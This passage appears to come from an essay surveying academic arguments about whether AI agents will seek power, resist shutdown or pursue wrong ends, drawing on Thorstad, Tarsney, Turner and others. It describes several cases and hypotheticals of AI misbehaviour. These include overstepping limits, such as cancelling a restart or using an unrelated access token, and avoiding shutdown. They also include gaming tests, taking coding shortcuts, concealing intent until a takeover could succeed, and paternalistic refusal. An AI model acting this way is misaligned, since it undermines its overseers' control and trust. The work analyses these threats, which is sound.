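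EV(*a*) ≤ EV(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone, as when someone donates to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed anyway, would make the alternative just as good.

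Suppose the maintenance agent cancels a server restart that would interrupt its six-hour job. If the job were certain to run without interruption, letting the server restart would be just as good for the agent, so it intended to prevent the interruption. Canceling the restart also delays a security update, but the agent didn't intend that delay, because guaranteeing it wouldn't protect the job.

On this account, an agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. An agent that doesn't realize the restart will interrupt its job has no reason to cancel the restart. Better reasoning can give it that reason without changing its goal.

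Ward and colleagues also describe a purely behavioral version of their test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed for the right end, so it had not been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied positions changed course to collect them.

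The test counts an outcome as intended if the agent acts differently when told that the outcome is guaranteed. It is less reliable with language models, because that statement can also change a model's behavior by giving it other information. For example, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence made it clearer what the text was about.

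### Whether agents will have dangerous ends

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges each part of the argument. He accepts that agents will probably have slightly wrong ends. An agent that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but hardly dangerous. The argument requires an agent that cares far too little about humanity losing control of its future, or that wants something else enough to accept that loss.

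Thorstad discusses two ways an agent could acquire a wrong end. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent that earned rewards for having few dry tomatoes in sight learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the agent may learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. When keys were plentiful, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumors to test drugs on them.

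Thorstad replies that language models are much less likely to make such errors, because they understand what people value. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

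However, a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what it will do. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected shortcuts in Ozer and Nti's workplace dilemmas but took them in most of its coding attempts. Arghal and colleagues found a language model that sometimes collected useless keys on its way to a goal. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known case of a misgeneralized goal comes close to what the argument requires. The known failures show that understanding people's values doesn't guarantee acting on them, but they don't show that small errors in an agent's ends will grow into catastrophic ones.

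### Whether power serves most ends

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) gave mathematical support for the premise that resources and freedom from interference are widely useful. Their theorems concern an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever has the highest reward. If we know nothing about the rewards, each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so a patient agent will prefer shutdown only one time in four.

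Thorstad objects that this result depends on how the designers set up the choice. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of nine harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. Dreamland contains nine of the twelve possible states, so by the same reasoning the agent should choose it 75 percent of the time. If so, designers could remove the threat just by offering agents Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are hardly better than being off, then counting states does not reliably predict whether it will avoid shutdown.

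In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to earlier skeptics, including Thorstad, with an argument that doesn't always depend on counting. He describes an agent's options as *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible final outcome. In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent that maximizes expected value can't do worse in the more powerful position and might do better. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we should therefore think it more likely than not to choose that position.

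Staying on roughly meets this definition, because an agent that remains on can usually get the same results as shutdown by doing nothing. So does free information, which the agent can ignore. But real choices seldom let an agent gain options without losing any. An agent that ignores a shutdown order gives up the chance to be a trusted assistant. Thorstad mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

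Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with an unknown end will probably choose. A version of his example has four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the others equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. Which position is better depends on what the agent wants:

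| The agent's end | Expected value if it rules out one outcome | Expected value if it favors one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one of the four outcomes | 1 | 0.83 |
| Bring about one of the four outcomes | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The argument is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to an agent with nearly any goal. Tarsney thinks the argument may be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to controlling everything.

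### Whether an agent would use such means

An agent may not seek power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. To threaten humanity, an agent must seek power to the point of permanently disempowering people, and few humans want anything like that.

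Tarsney's results don't imply that agents will rob banks, since robbery closes off the option of an honest life. But Thorstad is describing someone with decent ends, while the argument concerns agents whose ends are wrong. The PocketOS agent used an access token from an unrelated file because the token was useful for its goal. The gain in power was very small and the purpose mundane, but the case shows that an agent can take useful means regardless of whether anyone meant it to have them.

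An agent with a wrong end might also hold back only because it expects to fail. Suppose it values its present situation at 0.05, success in seizing power at 1, and failure at 0. It will try to seize power only if its chance of success is above 5 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it does what its operators want, and an observer could easily conclude that its ends are harmless. If better reasoning raises its chance to 10 percent, it will try. An agent that values its present situation at 0.6 would still not try at 10 percent. Good behavior from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger agent with the same ends would behave.

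Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about which ends an agent will have by counting the possible bad ones. There are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Their upbringing made bad values unlikely, and training might do the same for an agent. Tarsney doesn't dispute this. He treats ends as random to represent our ignorance, and says he hasn't argued that the ends of real agents will be anything like random. He adds that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Whether the chance is anywhere near that high depends on how well training works, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

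### Reasoning about ends

If the main danger is a wrong end, making agents better at deliberating about ends might reduce it. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that good reasoning about means is not enough. They begin with Russell's criticism of the usual approach, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. Like King Midas, we might get exactly what we asked for and regret it. Russell proposes that machines should try to learn what we want and remain uncertain about it, which gives them a reason to consult us and to let us switch them off.

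Wright and Sparks think that this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people can want things that aren't good. They argue that an agent should also be able to recognize and respond to reasons for and against an end. They call this *substantive* rationality, as opposed to *instrumental* rationality, which concerns only means. They don't claim that machines can have moral autonomy in Kant's sense. They also suggest that substantive rationality would explain why an agent should be uncertain about our ends, since the agent would have to keep asking whether those ends are worth pursuing.

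This proposal assumes that there are facts about which ends are good, that an agent can learn them, and that learning them would change what it does. The last assumption is doubtful, because the models that condemned cheating went on to cheat. Wright and Sparks also say that a machine isn't really intelligent if it doesn't do what there is good reason to do. Even if we use the word that way, a system that efficiently pursued a terrible end would be just as dangerous.

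An agent that judged ends for itself might also overrule people. *Human-centered AI* (Sparks and Wright, 2023) discusses a man who consistently prefers money to friends and other interests. An assistant that only learned his preferences would help him get rich, whereas an Aristotelian one would regard his end as bad for him and might refuse to help. Sparks and Wright acknowledge that this looks paternalistic, but reply that an assistant needs some conception of the good to avoid helping with harmful projects. They concede that a much more limited conception, based on preventing harm to others, might be enough.

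Reflection could also lead an agent away from the ends its makers intended. Suppose the maintenance agent has finished its patch and asks what the patch was for. It was for the build, and the build was for correct invoices. A good assistant should reason this way, but the agent could also ask why it serves the maintainer at all. It would find no answer in its requests, so it would have to work one out from tendencies that training left in it, and those may support several answers. It could conclude that its real aim is to be helpful in the way its makers intended, or that preventing harm matters most and it should therefore restrict what people are allowed to do.

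Training may produce an agent that behaves well in ordinary situations without settling what it should do in extraordinary ones. An agent that asks how its values would apply if it ran the company is considering a situation unlike any it met in training. If it can store its conclusions, one strange line of thought could shape its behavior for months. A good conclusion could last just as long, so reflection might also make an agent's good goals more stable.

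This worry depends on the assumptions that agents will question their basic ends, that they will act on their answers, and that good training won't reliably lead to good answers. People who think hard about their values usually end up with values close to those they started with, and a well-trained agent might too. But people share emotions and social needs that keep their values fairly stable, and nobody knows whether training gives a language model anything equivalent.

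Experiments on goal drift are only slightly relevant to this question. In Menon and colleagues' task, reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 switch to a newly assigned goal, but nothing prompted the model to reason about whether it should follow instructions at all.

### Accidents and wrong ends

The argument from instrumental convergence also assumes that a capable agent will pursue its end consistently. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) distinguishes an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one whose goals are inconsistent, as people's often are. In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, separate groups ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence, and the entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. However, a comment on the work points out that he rates a thermostat as highly coherent. Consistency in this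 sense is different from skill in pursuing an end, since a thermostat responds the same way every time but can't find a new way to heat the room if someone disconnects the boiler.

*The Hot Mess of AI* presents measurements suggesting that errors become more random as models reason and act for longer. It concludes that future failures may resemble industrial accidents, and gives the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If this is right, the remedies are mostly ordinary engineering ones, such as backups, delays before irreversible steps, and independent checks.

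Suppose 1,000 companies each run a maintenance agent every night, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly rewriting a test. About ten companies a night will get a bad test. If the errors are random and independent, the developers could ask each agent for two separate proposals and stop it unless both are to patch. This would prevent every bad rewrite but cause about twenty interruptions a night. If instead ten companies have code that always triggers the same wrong habit, both proposals will be to rewrite the test, and a rule that accepted any two matching proposals would allow all ten rewrites. The developers would need to change the training that produced the habit, or have something other than the agent check its work. Once they found the cause, though, they could fix all ten cases at once.

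Random error also makes long harmful plans harder to carry out. An agent with a 1 percent chance of ruining its plan at each step has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 steps, though an agent that can recover from its mistakes has a better chance. Even at 5 percent, if 100 agents independently try the same plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. Most of those attempts would fail, so random error still offers some protection if operators notice the failures and respond to them.

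*The Hot Mess of AI* argues that its results make it relatively more important to study badly chosen training goals, and less important to study how to restrain a perfect optimizer. As the paper's models, trained to imitate a minimizing program, got larger, their consistent error fell much faster than their random error, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This is reassuring if developers have chosen the right target, as the researchers had. If developers reward the wrong thing, the same pattern would mean that models learn the wrong aim early, while random errors still limit the harm they can do, and become more dangerous as they become more reliable.
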